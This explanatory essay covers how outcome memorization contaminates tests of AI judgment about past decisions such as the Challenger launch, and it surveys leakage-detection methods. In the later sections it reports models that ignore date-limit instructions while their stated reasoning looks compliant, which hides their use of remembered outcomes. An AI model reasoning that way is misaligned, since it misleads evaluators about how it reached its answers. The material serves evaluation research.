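# Evaluating AI Judgment on Past Decisions Whose Outcomes Are in the Training Data

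## Why a correct answer about a famous decision proves little

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A second round of training shapes how it answers questions. The model learns whatever helps it predict text, including facts, so if ten thousand documents mention how an event ended, the ending becomes very easy to predict.

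A model's training data is supposed to contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. For the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that many researchers have used, that date is October 2023. The training data may include the outcome of any earlier event that people wrote about.

Recall means producing an answer because the outcome, or commentary on it, was in the training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a test of live economic estimates, lists recall among the known hazards of evaluation because models can reproduce widely reported facts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the American unemployment rate in each month since 1990, without giving it any data. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for months before the training cutoff and 0.26 for months after it. Unemployment moves slowly enough that a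 guess can land within a quarter of a point, but guessing doesn't explain an average error of a few hundredths over thirty years.

Leakage occurs when information from after the decision reaches the model's answer by any route. The model may recall the outcome from its training data, or a search tool may return a later article. A carelessly worded question can also leak the outcome, as when a prompt about the launch decision mentions "the Challenger disaster".

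A model has seen more text about famous decisions than about others. This makes them a weaker test of its judgment than they seem, even though the facts are on record and experts have debated them thoroughly.

### The Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of January 28, 1986. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, which alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. At ignition, rising pressure opened a small gap in each joint, and the O-ring had to spring back into shape fast enough to keep the gap closed, which rubber does more slowly when it is cold.

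On the evening of January 27 the engineers put their case to NASA managers by telephone. The coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C) and had the worst leak of soot past a ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that colder rings would seal later and might not seal at all. NASA asked for numbers, and Boisjoly had none. Somebody on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

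The NASA managers on the call disliked Thiokol's advice not to launch. George Hardy, of the Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that no launch rule mentioned joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

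Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to report the dispute to his own superiors, and Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the officials at the top of the launch chain, did not know before the launch that Thiokol had objected. The air temperature was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Smoke came from a joint on the right booster within the first second. The shuttle began to break up about 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

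In its report later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The people on the call had compared the temperatures of only those flights on which a ring had suffered damage, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no visible pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern, which the people on the call could have found themselves. Rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights with joints at 63°F or below.

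### Three questions that need different answer keys

The question "Was the launch a mistake?" can mean any of three things, and a test that uses it needs a separate answer key (the answer counted as correct) for each.

One question is how likely the loss of the shuttle was, given what Thiokol and NASA had in front of them on the evening of January 27. The answer is a forecast, so the real outcome is the right key. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because the shuttle was lost, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of losing it would score (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so the first forecaster does much worse on this one launch.

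A forecast of 20% may still have been exactly right. If one launch in five fails under such conditions, a forecaster who says 20% each time will average a score of 0.16 over many launches, and no other fixed number does better. Scoring forecasts against outcomes is fair only over many forecasts, and only if the forecaster did not already know the outcomes. A model that recalls the accident and answers 99% scores 0.0001, which is better than any honest forecaster could have expected that night.

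A verdict question is about what the authority decided, such as the court's ruling in a legal test. The Challenger case has two authorities. Thiokol and NASA managers approved the launch, and a commission condemned their decision a few months later. In either case, the answer is checked against a document. Thiokol's fax recommending launch would have read the same if the joint had held, so the explosion has no bearing on the managers' verdict. A model can be very good at verdict questions by predicting how the institution behaves, without being able to judge what is right.

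Whether they should have launched, given what could be known at the time, is a normative judgment that no event settles. If the joint had held, the engineers' evidence would have been just as strong and the managers' reasons for overriding it just as weak. The safe return of the January 1985 flight, which had soot behind its rings, did not show that flying in the cold was sensible. People judge decisions more harshly after bad results (outcome bias) and think results were more predictable than they were (hindsight bias), so the real outcome is a tempting but wrong answer key. The key has to come from expert opinion or from a rule that the tester fixes in advance.

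Whoever writes that key must also decide whose knowledge counts and whether to include what people could have known, since the explosion settles neither question. Moore and Aldrich approved the launch without hearing of the objection, and their approval looks defensible given the information that reached them. Mulloy, however, had heard the whole argument. The data showing damage on four flights out of four were in the files, but nobody on the call had compiled them.

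The hardest question about the Challenger launch decision is who carried the burden of proof. Boisjoly testified that the meeting had required the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when a flight review normally requires proof that it is safe. Lund described the same reversal and said that Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, observed that the engineers could never have proved this, because five of the joints did not fail. The evidence therefore supports launching if the objectors carry the burden, but not if the people who want to fly do. A test that leaves this question open will mark "they should not have launched" as correct even if the answer rests on a mistaken view of the burden or doesn't consider it.

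### The ending and the received opinion

A model can recall both the outcome of a famous decision and the opinion of it that later writers settled on. There is a great deal of such opinion about the Challenger launch.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first saw in the Commission's report "amoral, calculating managers" who had ignored the dangers under pressure to keep flying. AHRQ (2005), an American government agency for health care research, called the schedule-pressure explanation a widely held belief in its notice of the book Vaughan went on to write. That book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejects the story of misconduct. It describes the launch as a disastrous mistake made in an organisation that had grown used to explaining away bad test results, a habit Vaughan called the normalization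 of deviance. Teachers in other fields now use the case to illustrate the phrase, and Vaughan's explanation has become received opinion too. When a model answers that NASA had normalized deviance, the answer is informed and possibly correct, but a student who had only skimmed the book could give the same one.

Hiding the outcome doesn't stop a model from drawing on later analysis of the decision. Suppose a tester gives the model a record of the Challenger teleconference that stops at 11 p.m. and asks whether to launch. Models can often identify a case even after a tester removes names and numbers. If the model identifies this one, it can use the Rogers Commission's findings and Vaughan's, as well as its knowledge of the explosion. Even if its training data somehow omitted the explosion, the data could still include many engineering-ethics handouts that present Boisjoly as the hero.

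Less obviously, received opinion can also determine which facts look important. On the night of the decision, the O-rings were one of several concerns. Rockwell, another shuttle contractor, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and heavy seas were keeping the booster recovery ships out of position. The flight's readiness paperwork was several inches thick and contained no mention of the O-ring problem. Anyone who reads that file today looks for the O-rings first, and we should expect the same of a model trained on forty years of writing about them.

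Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might label the article optimistic, while a model whose training included the 2008 crash might label it negative. The prompt contains nothing from after 2007, but information about the crash is encoded in the second model's parameters and affects how it classifies the article. As a rule of thumb, they consider a task vulnerable if knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. Copying a temperature from one of Thiokol's charts is therefore usually safe, but picking out the "main risk" in the file is not.

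Unlike a forecast, a judgment about whether a decision was sound when it was made should not change when the judge learns the outcome, because what happened afterwards is irrelevant to that question. Yet real judges, including humans, do change their judgments. Part of testing an AI's normative judgment is therefore checking whether knowing the outcome affects it, rather than assuming that it doesn't.

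The Commission had good grounds for its conclusion, so a model that repeats it is giving a sensible answer. But the ability to repeat it won't help with decisions that nobody has written about yet, and those are usually the ones people want advice on.

### The non-identification argument

Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that a correct answer shows little about a model's judgment when the model may have learned the outcome in training. They wrote about economic forecasts, but the argument applies to any question where knowing what happened later can change the answer.

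Take a question Q, asked as of some past date t. Let θ stand for the parameters of the model as it exists, trained on everything up to its cutoff. Let θₜ stand for the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text available at date t and nothing later. Write δ for the rule by which a model picks its highest-scoring answer, and P for any extra instruction, such as "use only what people knew in January 1986". Then

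- the tester wants Y* = δ(θₜ, Q), the answer of a model that never saw the ending;
- the tester gets Y = δ(θ, Q, P), the answer of a model that did.

Nobody has θₜ, the parameters of the model without later knowledge, and the existing model's answer, Y, does not reveal the answer that model would have given, Y*. Suppose Y is "do not launch", and imagine two worlds in which the existing model is identical. In the first, the model without later knowledge would also have said "do not launch". In the second, it would have said "launch". Everything the tester can observe is the same in both worlds, so no observation can show which one is real. The same argument works for any answer in place of "launch", so Y rules out nothing about Y*. The only technical assumption is that for every possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it, which hardly anyone would dispute for a large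 neural network. Asking again with different instructions does not help, because the same two worlds can be built around each new reply.

A model could answer correctly about a famous decision through skill or through memory of the outcome. Econometricians would call the model's skill "non-identified" because the data are consistent with contradictory values of it.

A wrong answer is no more informative than a correct one. The model may have reasoned from the old facts and erred, or it may be imitating someone with the beliefs of the period, which it absorbed in training. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), an early attempt to elicit past economic expectations from a GPT model, acknowledged that the training text might discuss the later values. It found almost no correlation between the model's expectations and the actual values, and concluded that memorisation was not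 behind its results. If Lopez-Lira and colleagues are right, that conclusion does not follow, because a model can contain the true figure and still imitate a forecaster who lacked it.

The proof shows that a tester cannot infer skill from a score alone. It reaches its extreme result, that outputs carry no information about Y*, by assuming nothing about how θ and θₜ are related. That is a very sceptical starting point. Most people would grant that a model which handles hundreds of unfamiliar problems well would probably have handled this one decently without knowing the ending. Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves say that the two explanations cannot be told apart "without additional assumptions", and much of the later work looks for assumptions that a tester can defend. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), for instance, keeps the old data and tries to diagnose the effect of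 later knowledge from the probabilities a model gives to the first token of its answer. The difficulty also goes away for events after the training cutoff, because the available model is then the one the tester wants to evaluate.

Two hypothetical models could both score 20 out of 20 on a test of famous decisions with agreed answers. Model A, which has seen none of the decisions in training, works through the facts of each and weighs the considerations. Model B has seen them all and recalls the answers without weighing anything. If a tester initially thought a new model was equally likely to be like A or B, a perfect score should not change that view.

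Model A is unrealistically accurate, however. Famous decisions are mostly hard ones, over which competent people disagreed at the time. If A is instead a strong reasoner with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the 20 decisions right, its chance of a perfect score is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If B's memory is 99% reliable for each decision, its chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A perfect score is then about 70 times more likely from B, which relies on memory, than from A, which relies on reasoning. Lopez-Lira and colleagues similarly take implausibly high accuracy in their own results as a sign that instructions to ignore later events are failing. A middling score would not rule out memorization either, because the model may be imitating the judgments of the period.

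Real models are mixtures of A and B, and a single answer may contain some of each. But the two would differ on a case that is not on the list. If both were given the Challenger file, altered to show the joints at 75°F and a spotless record of earlier flights, Model A's answer would change to launch, while Model B's would still be no because it depends on recognising the shuttle.

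## Measuring how much the model already knows

Before altering any case, a tester can check how much a model remembers about the real ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that a tester cannot separate skill from memory using forecasts of events before the training cutoff alone. The methods below therefore gather more evidence, and each relies on an assumption about how to interpret it.

A tester wants to know whether the model has stored the outcome and whether that affected its answer. A historian who knows how the Challenger flight ended can still assess an engineering chart from 1986 on its merits, and perhaps a model can too. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls storing the outcome "memorization" and using it when the question forbids doing so "temporal leakage."

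### Asking for the outcome and nothing else

The most direct test is to ask the model what happened. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025; also titled *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*) builds a statistical test on this idea. Economists say a forecast has lookahead bias when it draws on information from after its date.

Gao and colleagues call their measure of recall Lookahead Propensity (LAP), and they changed its definition between versions of their paper. In the December 2025 draft, LAP measured how familiar the model was with the text of the prompt, on the theory that a model trained on a headline had probably also seen the news that followed. In the 2026 revision, they dropped that inference and measured recall of the outcome itself. The discussion below uses the revised definition.

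Their example is a headline of July 28, 2020, which reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients. In the forecasting prompt, the model reads the headline and says whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price. A separate prompt leaves the headline out. It asks whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on July 29, and tells the model to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". LAP is the probability that the model gives to the two committed answers:

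LAP = P(up) + P(down)

For Kodak, P(up) was about 0.9999. A LAP near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, and one near 0 means that it answers "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so the model cannot be basing its answer on news analysis. The answer could still be a false memory, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether the direction was right. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. The recalled direction predicted the next day's return only in the half of cases with higher LAP.

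That establishes memory. To find out whether memory affected the forecasts, they fitted a regression. Let μ̂ be the forecast (+1 for good, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad) and Y the next day's return:

Y = β₁μ̂ + β₂LAP + β₃(LAP × μ̂) + error

A forecast one step more favourable goes with a return that is higher by β₁ + β₃LAP. The interaction coefficient β₃ measures how much this difference in return grows as recall gets stronger. If the model works only from the headline, β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ is the sign of contamination, because it means the model forecasts better on days whose outcomes it can recall. The test is one-sided, so a negative β₃ does not count as evidence of leakage.

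Gao and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.141 percentage points and β₃ at 0.162. A one-step increase in the forecast was therefore associated with a return 0.14 points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when its recall was certain. They repeated the analysis by having the model forecast capital spending from 106,994 transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with investors. β₃ was again positive, but barely statistically significant.

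As a check, they ran the headline test on data from 2024, after the cutoff. LAP fell to practically zero, as it should if it measures memory, and β₃ was no longer significant. The loss of significance adds little, because a regression can't measure the effect of LAP when LAP hardly varies. More surprisingly, each step in the forecast corresponded to 0.44 points in 2024, about twice the average for the earlier years, so a tester who had only compared accuracy before and after the cutoff would have concluded that memory gave no help.

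A positive β₃ does not quite prove leakage, because turbulent days could also produce one. Newspapers write most about these days, and average LAP was highest in 2020. A correct "good" is also worth more percentage points on a turbulent day, whether or not the model remembers the day. The proof behind the test rules this out by assuming that recall is unrelated to the size of the surprise, but we cannot check that assumption with the 2024 data because LAP barely varies in them. Answers to the recall question can also reflect something other than memory. In the capital-spending test, the model's tiny leanings towards "up" or "down" still predicted spending after the cutoff, when it could not have seen the figures, perhaps because they reflected the type of company.

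The test can miss heavy contamination if the forecasts are numbers. Gao and colleagues write a contaminated forecast as μ + γLu, where μ is the best forecast possible without leakage, u is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, L is how much of the outcome the model has stored, and γ is how much of the stored part enters the forecast. If the variance of u is three times that of μ, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is 1 with no leakage and 1.5 when γL is one third. But the slope is 1 again when γL reaches 1, because the forecast then equals the outcome. The proof therefore requires that the slope never fall as LAP rises, which a tester can check by grouping cases by LAP. Forecasts of "good" or "bad" avoid the problem because their slope keeps rising as more of them are correct.

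The slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) show that average LAP for the headlines fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. The model recalled almost nothing from the last year before its official cutoff, probably because people keep writing about events for years, so its training data contained less about 2023 than about earlier years. The cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to how much a model remembers of the events before it.

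The regression has a more basic problem with famous decisions, because it needs cases with different levels of recall. Any large model will answer correctly if asked whether Challenger reached orbit. A mix of famous and obscure court rulings suits the method better, and researchers testing legal prediction already use a similar method in which they give the model only a case's citation. Testers of normative judgment would also have to ask the model what later writers thought of the decision, because it can adopt their opinion without using the outcome.

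### Predictions nobody could have made

Leaked knowledge sometimes shows in the forecast itself. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2-70B transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. That name did not exist until February 2020, so the model could not have inferred it from a 2019 transcript. The model also mentioned pandemics or disease outbreaks 3.6 times as often when predicting risks for 2020 as when predicting them for 2019.

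They also asked the model to pick the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, it was right 70–80% of the time. The argument here depends on close races being unpredictable. Researchers commonly assume this, but it is less certain than the date of a word. A biography may show who already held the seat, which might give a forecaster who didn't know the result a small edge, but it is hard to believe the edge would be that large.

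These tests detect leaked knowledge only when it would have been surprising at the time, so they miss most of what a model might leak. Thiokol's engineers were worried about the O-rings before the launch, so a model that warns about them in a memo dated January 1986 has not shown knowledge that was unavailable then, even if it got the warning from the Commission's report. Vocabulary can help reveal opinions that became accepted later. If the memo says that NASA has normalized deviance, the model is drawing on Vaughan's book, which came out ten years later, but a vocabulary check would miss the same idea in plainer words.

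### Changing today's date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to look for later knowledge without needing a surprise. It uses two prompts that differ only in the date given as today's. The first says that today is May 15, 2005, gives the American interest rate, growth and inflation at that time, forbids any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. The second says that today is February 15, 2030. A model that used only the figures and what people knew in 2002 should have no reason to treat the two prompts differently.

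A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so Eliseev and Seleznev drew 100 forecasts from each prompt and compared the distributions. They did this for growth, inflation and interest rates at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The figures for November 2008 showed weak growth, fairly high inflation and a very low interest rate. When given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. When given the date 2030, they treated the same figures as a warning of inflation.

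This shows that the models disobeyed the instruction, but not that they used the answer. Anyone following the news in November 2008 knew about the crisis, and a forecaster working then could fairly have used it. The prompt forbade it only because Eliseev and Seleznev had set the limit at a date three years earlier. They read a sample of the responses by hand and found very few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

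A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the forecast date. All three models failed this version too, but here a model may fail because it knows the future or simply because it knows a lot about the period, such as what officials were saying at the time. Eliseev and Seleznev call the effect of such background knowledge context bias. Using such knowledge is legitimate, but it makes past performance a bad guide to future performance, because the model will lack the same background for dates after its training. At least one answer clearly showed hindsight, since Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009 in a forecast dated August 2008.

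A model could fail without leaking if it has particular associations with the year 2030. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit close to the models' release and varied the pretended date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly moved much less than they had between real and fake dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season. A model could also pass while leaking, by using the same forbidden knowledge under both dates. The figures themselves might allow this, since growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero fit the spring of 2021 fairly well, whatever date the prompt gives.

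### Auditing the written reasons

When a model explains its answer, a tester can check the explanation for facts from after the date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, turned this into a procedure:

1. A language model splits the explanation into claims, each stating one fact, and sorts them by type.
2. Claims about the outcome or its aftermath always count as leaked, and definitions and standing background facts never do. For dated events, measurements and publications, a web search finds the earliest date on which the public could have known the claim. A basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season, for example, became knowable only in April 2019.
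3. The language model predicts the outcome again from random selections of the claims. The average change in its prediction when a claim joins the selection is the claim's Shapley value, φ, a measure of contribution that comes from game theory.
4. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that belongs to leaked claims.

With ℓᵢ equal to 1 if claim i leaked and 0 if it did not, the rate is

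Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Suppose an explanation has four claims with influences of 5, 2, 2 and 1, and only the most influential one leaked. The rate is 5/10, or 0.5, although only a quarter of the claims leaked.

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to 350 predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. With no date limit in the prompt, the leakage rate was 0.240 for the salaries of 152 basketball players and 0.171 for 100 rankings of shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. The rate was 0.003 for 98 US Supreme Court cases.

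They attribute the court result to legal prediction's reliance on precedents that were public years before the ruling. This reasonably accounts for the explanations, but a model that remembers a ruling can also defend it using only old precedents, and the audit would not detect that. The model's mediocre accuracy is better evidence against widespread recall. Its Brier score was 0.205, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%, and reliable memory would have brought it close to zero. This evidence is also imperfect, because the cases run up to 2026 and the model could not have seen the latest ones.

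The share rankings show that an audit of a model's explanations can miss much of the leakage. Without a date limit, the model's rankings had a correlation of 0.543 with the real ones. Adding a line that told it to use only information from before the period cut the leakage rate from 0.171 to 0.034, but the correlation only fell to 0.523. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the model only claims that they had dated to before the period, the correlation dropped to 0.167. Some of that drop may come from having less evidence. Still, the instruction seems to have removed mentions of the pandemic from the explanations without removing much of its influence on the rankings. Other researchers have also found leakage in answers whose stated reasoning showed none.

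Eliseev and Seleznev had the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for November 2008 often included no forbidden event and were sensibly reasoned from the figures in the prompt. They looked suspicious only when compared with the explanations for 2030, in which the model argued the opposite from the same figures.

The weighting may also understate the influence of a leaked claim. The model that re-predicts from selected claims has the same memory as before, so it may give the remembered answer whichever claims it receives.

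### Checking memory before counting leaks

A low leakage rate means little if the model never knew the outcome, so Liu and colleagues test its memory first. They ask each question about a single event with no date limit and keep only the ones the model gets right. They then ask those questions again as if from an earlier date and count how often the model gives the real answer.

One of the four tasks covers the share prices of seven large technology companies. The model predicts a price one year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. When the prompt only told the models to assume the earlier date, GPT-4o leaked in 87% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 87% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 36%. An instruction not to use later information reduced these rates to 7%, 44% and 6%. All three models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

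GPT-4o's leakage rate improved after the instruction, but the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to about $491. Whatever the cause, the model was not forecasting sensibly from old information. It may have been producing numbers far from the price it had memorized. Such answers depend on the memorized price as much as copies of it do, but the leakage rate does not count them as leaks.

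Another task tells the model to pretend it is an earlier date and asks exactly when an unforeseeable event happened, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012. The only acceptable response is to decline. GPT-4o gave the real date in 67% of cases when the pretend date was a week before the event, 34% when it was a month before and 12% when it was a year before. The wording of the question may explain part of this, because it says in the past tense that the ship ran aground, which contradicts the pretend date. Giving the real date is arguably a sensible way to resolve that contradiction.

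In the remaining tasks, the model must list either facts about a topic or notable research papers, using only what was available before a given date. Leakage in these tasks mixes hindsight with confusion about dates. GPT-4o's leakage rate for papers was 82%, and the explicit instruction did not lower it.

Liu and colleagues found that better recall went with more leakage in the tasks about single events. If that holds for newer models, leakage will increase as models store more. Their memory check is strict, so a model that remembers the month of a shipwreck but not the day is left out of the count as though it knew nothing. Yet even a vague memory that things went badly may be enough for hindsight to affect how a model judges a decision.

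### Looking inside the network

The tests so far infer recall from a model's answers. Another possibility is to look at the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer, called activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations at the last token of a question, just before the model starts its answer. They did this for questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and for questions that need memory, such as the capital of a country. They then subtracted one average from the other:

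r = (mean activation on reasoning questions) − (mean activation on memory questions)

The result is a direction, r, in the space of activations, and a new question's position along it shows which group the question resembles. The method separated the two groups in all four of the small models tested, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a broad exam required, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along r in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

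To test whether the direction r affects performance, the researchers changed the models' activations. Adding a multiple of r raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions from 29% to 45%, although most gains on other models and tests were much smaller. Subtracting a multiple of r generally helped with memory questions.

One experiment by Hong and colleagues resembles the problem of famous decisions. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Symbolic contains versions of its problems with the numbers and other details changed. When the researchers weakened the reasoning direction, accuracy fell further on the changed problems than on the originals, and a slight weakening even improved performance on the originals. They took this as a sign that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering it from memory, even though the problems appear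 to test only reasoning.

This is still far from a detector for hindsight. The direction r comes from differences between kinds of question, and "Should they have launched?" is a reasoning question in form even if the model answers it by repeating the Commission's conclusion. Hong and colleagues did not test forecasts or verdicts, and most of their problems had short answers. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers usually lack for the leading commercial models.

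### Why a pass is weaker than a failure

Sarkar and Vafa call their tests one-sided, and the other methods are too. Each checks for only one sign of leakage, and leakage can occur without that sign. If a model's forecast as of 2019 contains the term "COVID-19", later information has reached the answer. If it doesn't, the model may know nothing about the pandemic, or may have lowered its forecast for airlines because of the pandemic but cited fuel costs as the reason.

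Failing a test is strong evidence of contamination only if the test's assumptions are sound. They are firm for a word that did not yet exist and looser for the regression and the fake dates. A failure also doesn't show that the model's judgment was bad, or how much of its accuracy came from memory. Gao and colleagues, for instance, claim to identify only the sign of γ, not its size.

Passing a contamination test is some evidence that a model's answers are clean. Suppose a tester thinks contamination is as likely as not, and uses a test that catches it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A pass then raises the probability that the answers are clean from 50% to about 71%. If the test caught contamination 95% of the time, a pass would raise it to about 95%. To measure how often a real test catches contamination, researchers would have to try it on models that differ only in whether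 their training data included the outcome.

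## Making the model ignorant: instructions to forget and models trained on older text

A tester who finds that a model has memorized an outcome can still try to get an answer that doesn't depend on it. The simpler way is to use a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer using only what people knew before a stated date. The tester can also train a new model only on text from before that date, which takes far more computation.

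Prompted cutoffs worked poorly in the leakage tests. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, ranked shares almost as accurately with a date limit as without one. But those tests didn't compare prompted models with a model that didn't know the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison.

### Pretended and real ignorance

Li and colleagues had nine models forecast the answers to 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. The models' training cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. The answers to 201 questions came out before the earliest cutoff, so every model may have seen them. The other 276 answers came out after the latest cutoff, so no model had seen them.

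Each model forecast each question in four ways. The prompt either had no date limit or told the model to use only information from before January 1, 2023, and it asked either for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. Li and colleagues ran everything three times and averaged the forecasts. With the date limit in force, they call the model's position on the earlier questions "simulated ignorance" and its position on the later ones "true ignorance". They compare the two using Brier scores:

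gap = (mean score on later questions) − (mean score on earlier questions)

A model that could forget on request would have no more information about the earlier answers than the later ones, so it would score about the same on both sets if they were equally hard.

All nine models had a substantial gap. The instruction made forecasts on the earlier questions worse, as intended, but it closed only 48% of the gap that existed without it. It closed 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make it harder to test a model on famous decisions.

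Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to make the date-limit instruction work. Without a date limit, reasoning made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones, perhaps because a model that answers at once can recall the outcome.

Three of the nine models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) are reasoning models, trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) to work through problems at length before answering. Their average gap was 0.086 for immediate answers, against 0.064 for the other six. With step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067, so any effect of reasoning under the date limit was to widen them slightly.

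The scores suggest that many answers did not obey the date limit, but reading the reasoning would not have exposed this. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for facts from after the limit and found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers, a difference too small to matter. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. The reasoning models' answers were also more often logically consistent (99.4% against 96.7%).

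Later knowledge is easier to detect in some of the examples Li and colleagues print than in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and it cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that came after the date limit. Anyone checking would have caught that. On the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a lasting ceasefire within a year is rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and answered 4%. Its response contained nothing from after January 2023, so a reader can't tell whether it lowered the number because its training data showed that the war went on or simply made a sensible forecast.

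Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model that remembers the outcome learns to write acceptable-looking reasoning that leads to it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models remember more.

### Were the later questions harder?

The gap shows leakage only if the later questions were no harder than the earlier ones. Li and colleagues checked this with human forecasts. In the first two weeks of each question, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. They compared this with the models' average scores of 0.11 and 0.24, a difference of 0.13.

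That 0.13 seems to be the wrong number. The gaps under the date limit were 0.086 for three models and 0.064 for six, which averages to about 0.07. If 0.07 is the 52% of the gap that remained after the instruction, the gap without the instruction was about 0.14. So 0.13 is probably the gap with no date limit, and 0.11 is indeed the score that Li and colleagues give elsewhere for models answering without one. The fair comparison is 0.07 against 0.011, which supports the same conclusion about half as strongly.

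The human baseline is also crude. The human scores are close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so they may show only that people knew little about either set in the first two weeks.

The baseline also doesn't account for how far the questions are from the date limit, because the human forecasters had that week's news for both the earlier and the later questions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would use no information from after January 1, 2023, so it would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. We would expect it to do worse on the later ones even if it leaked nothing.

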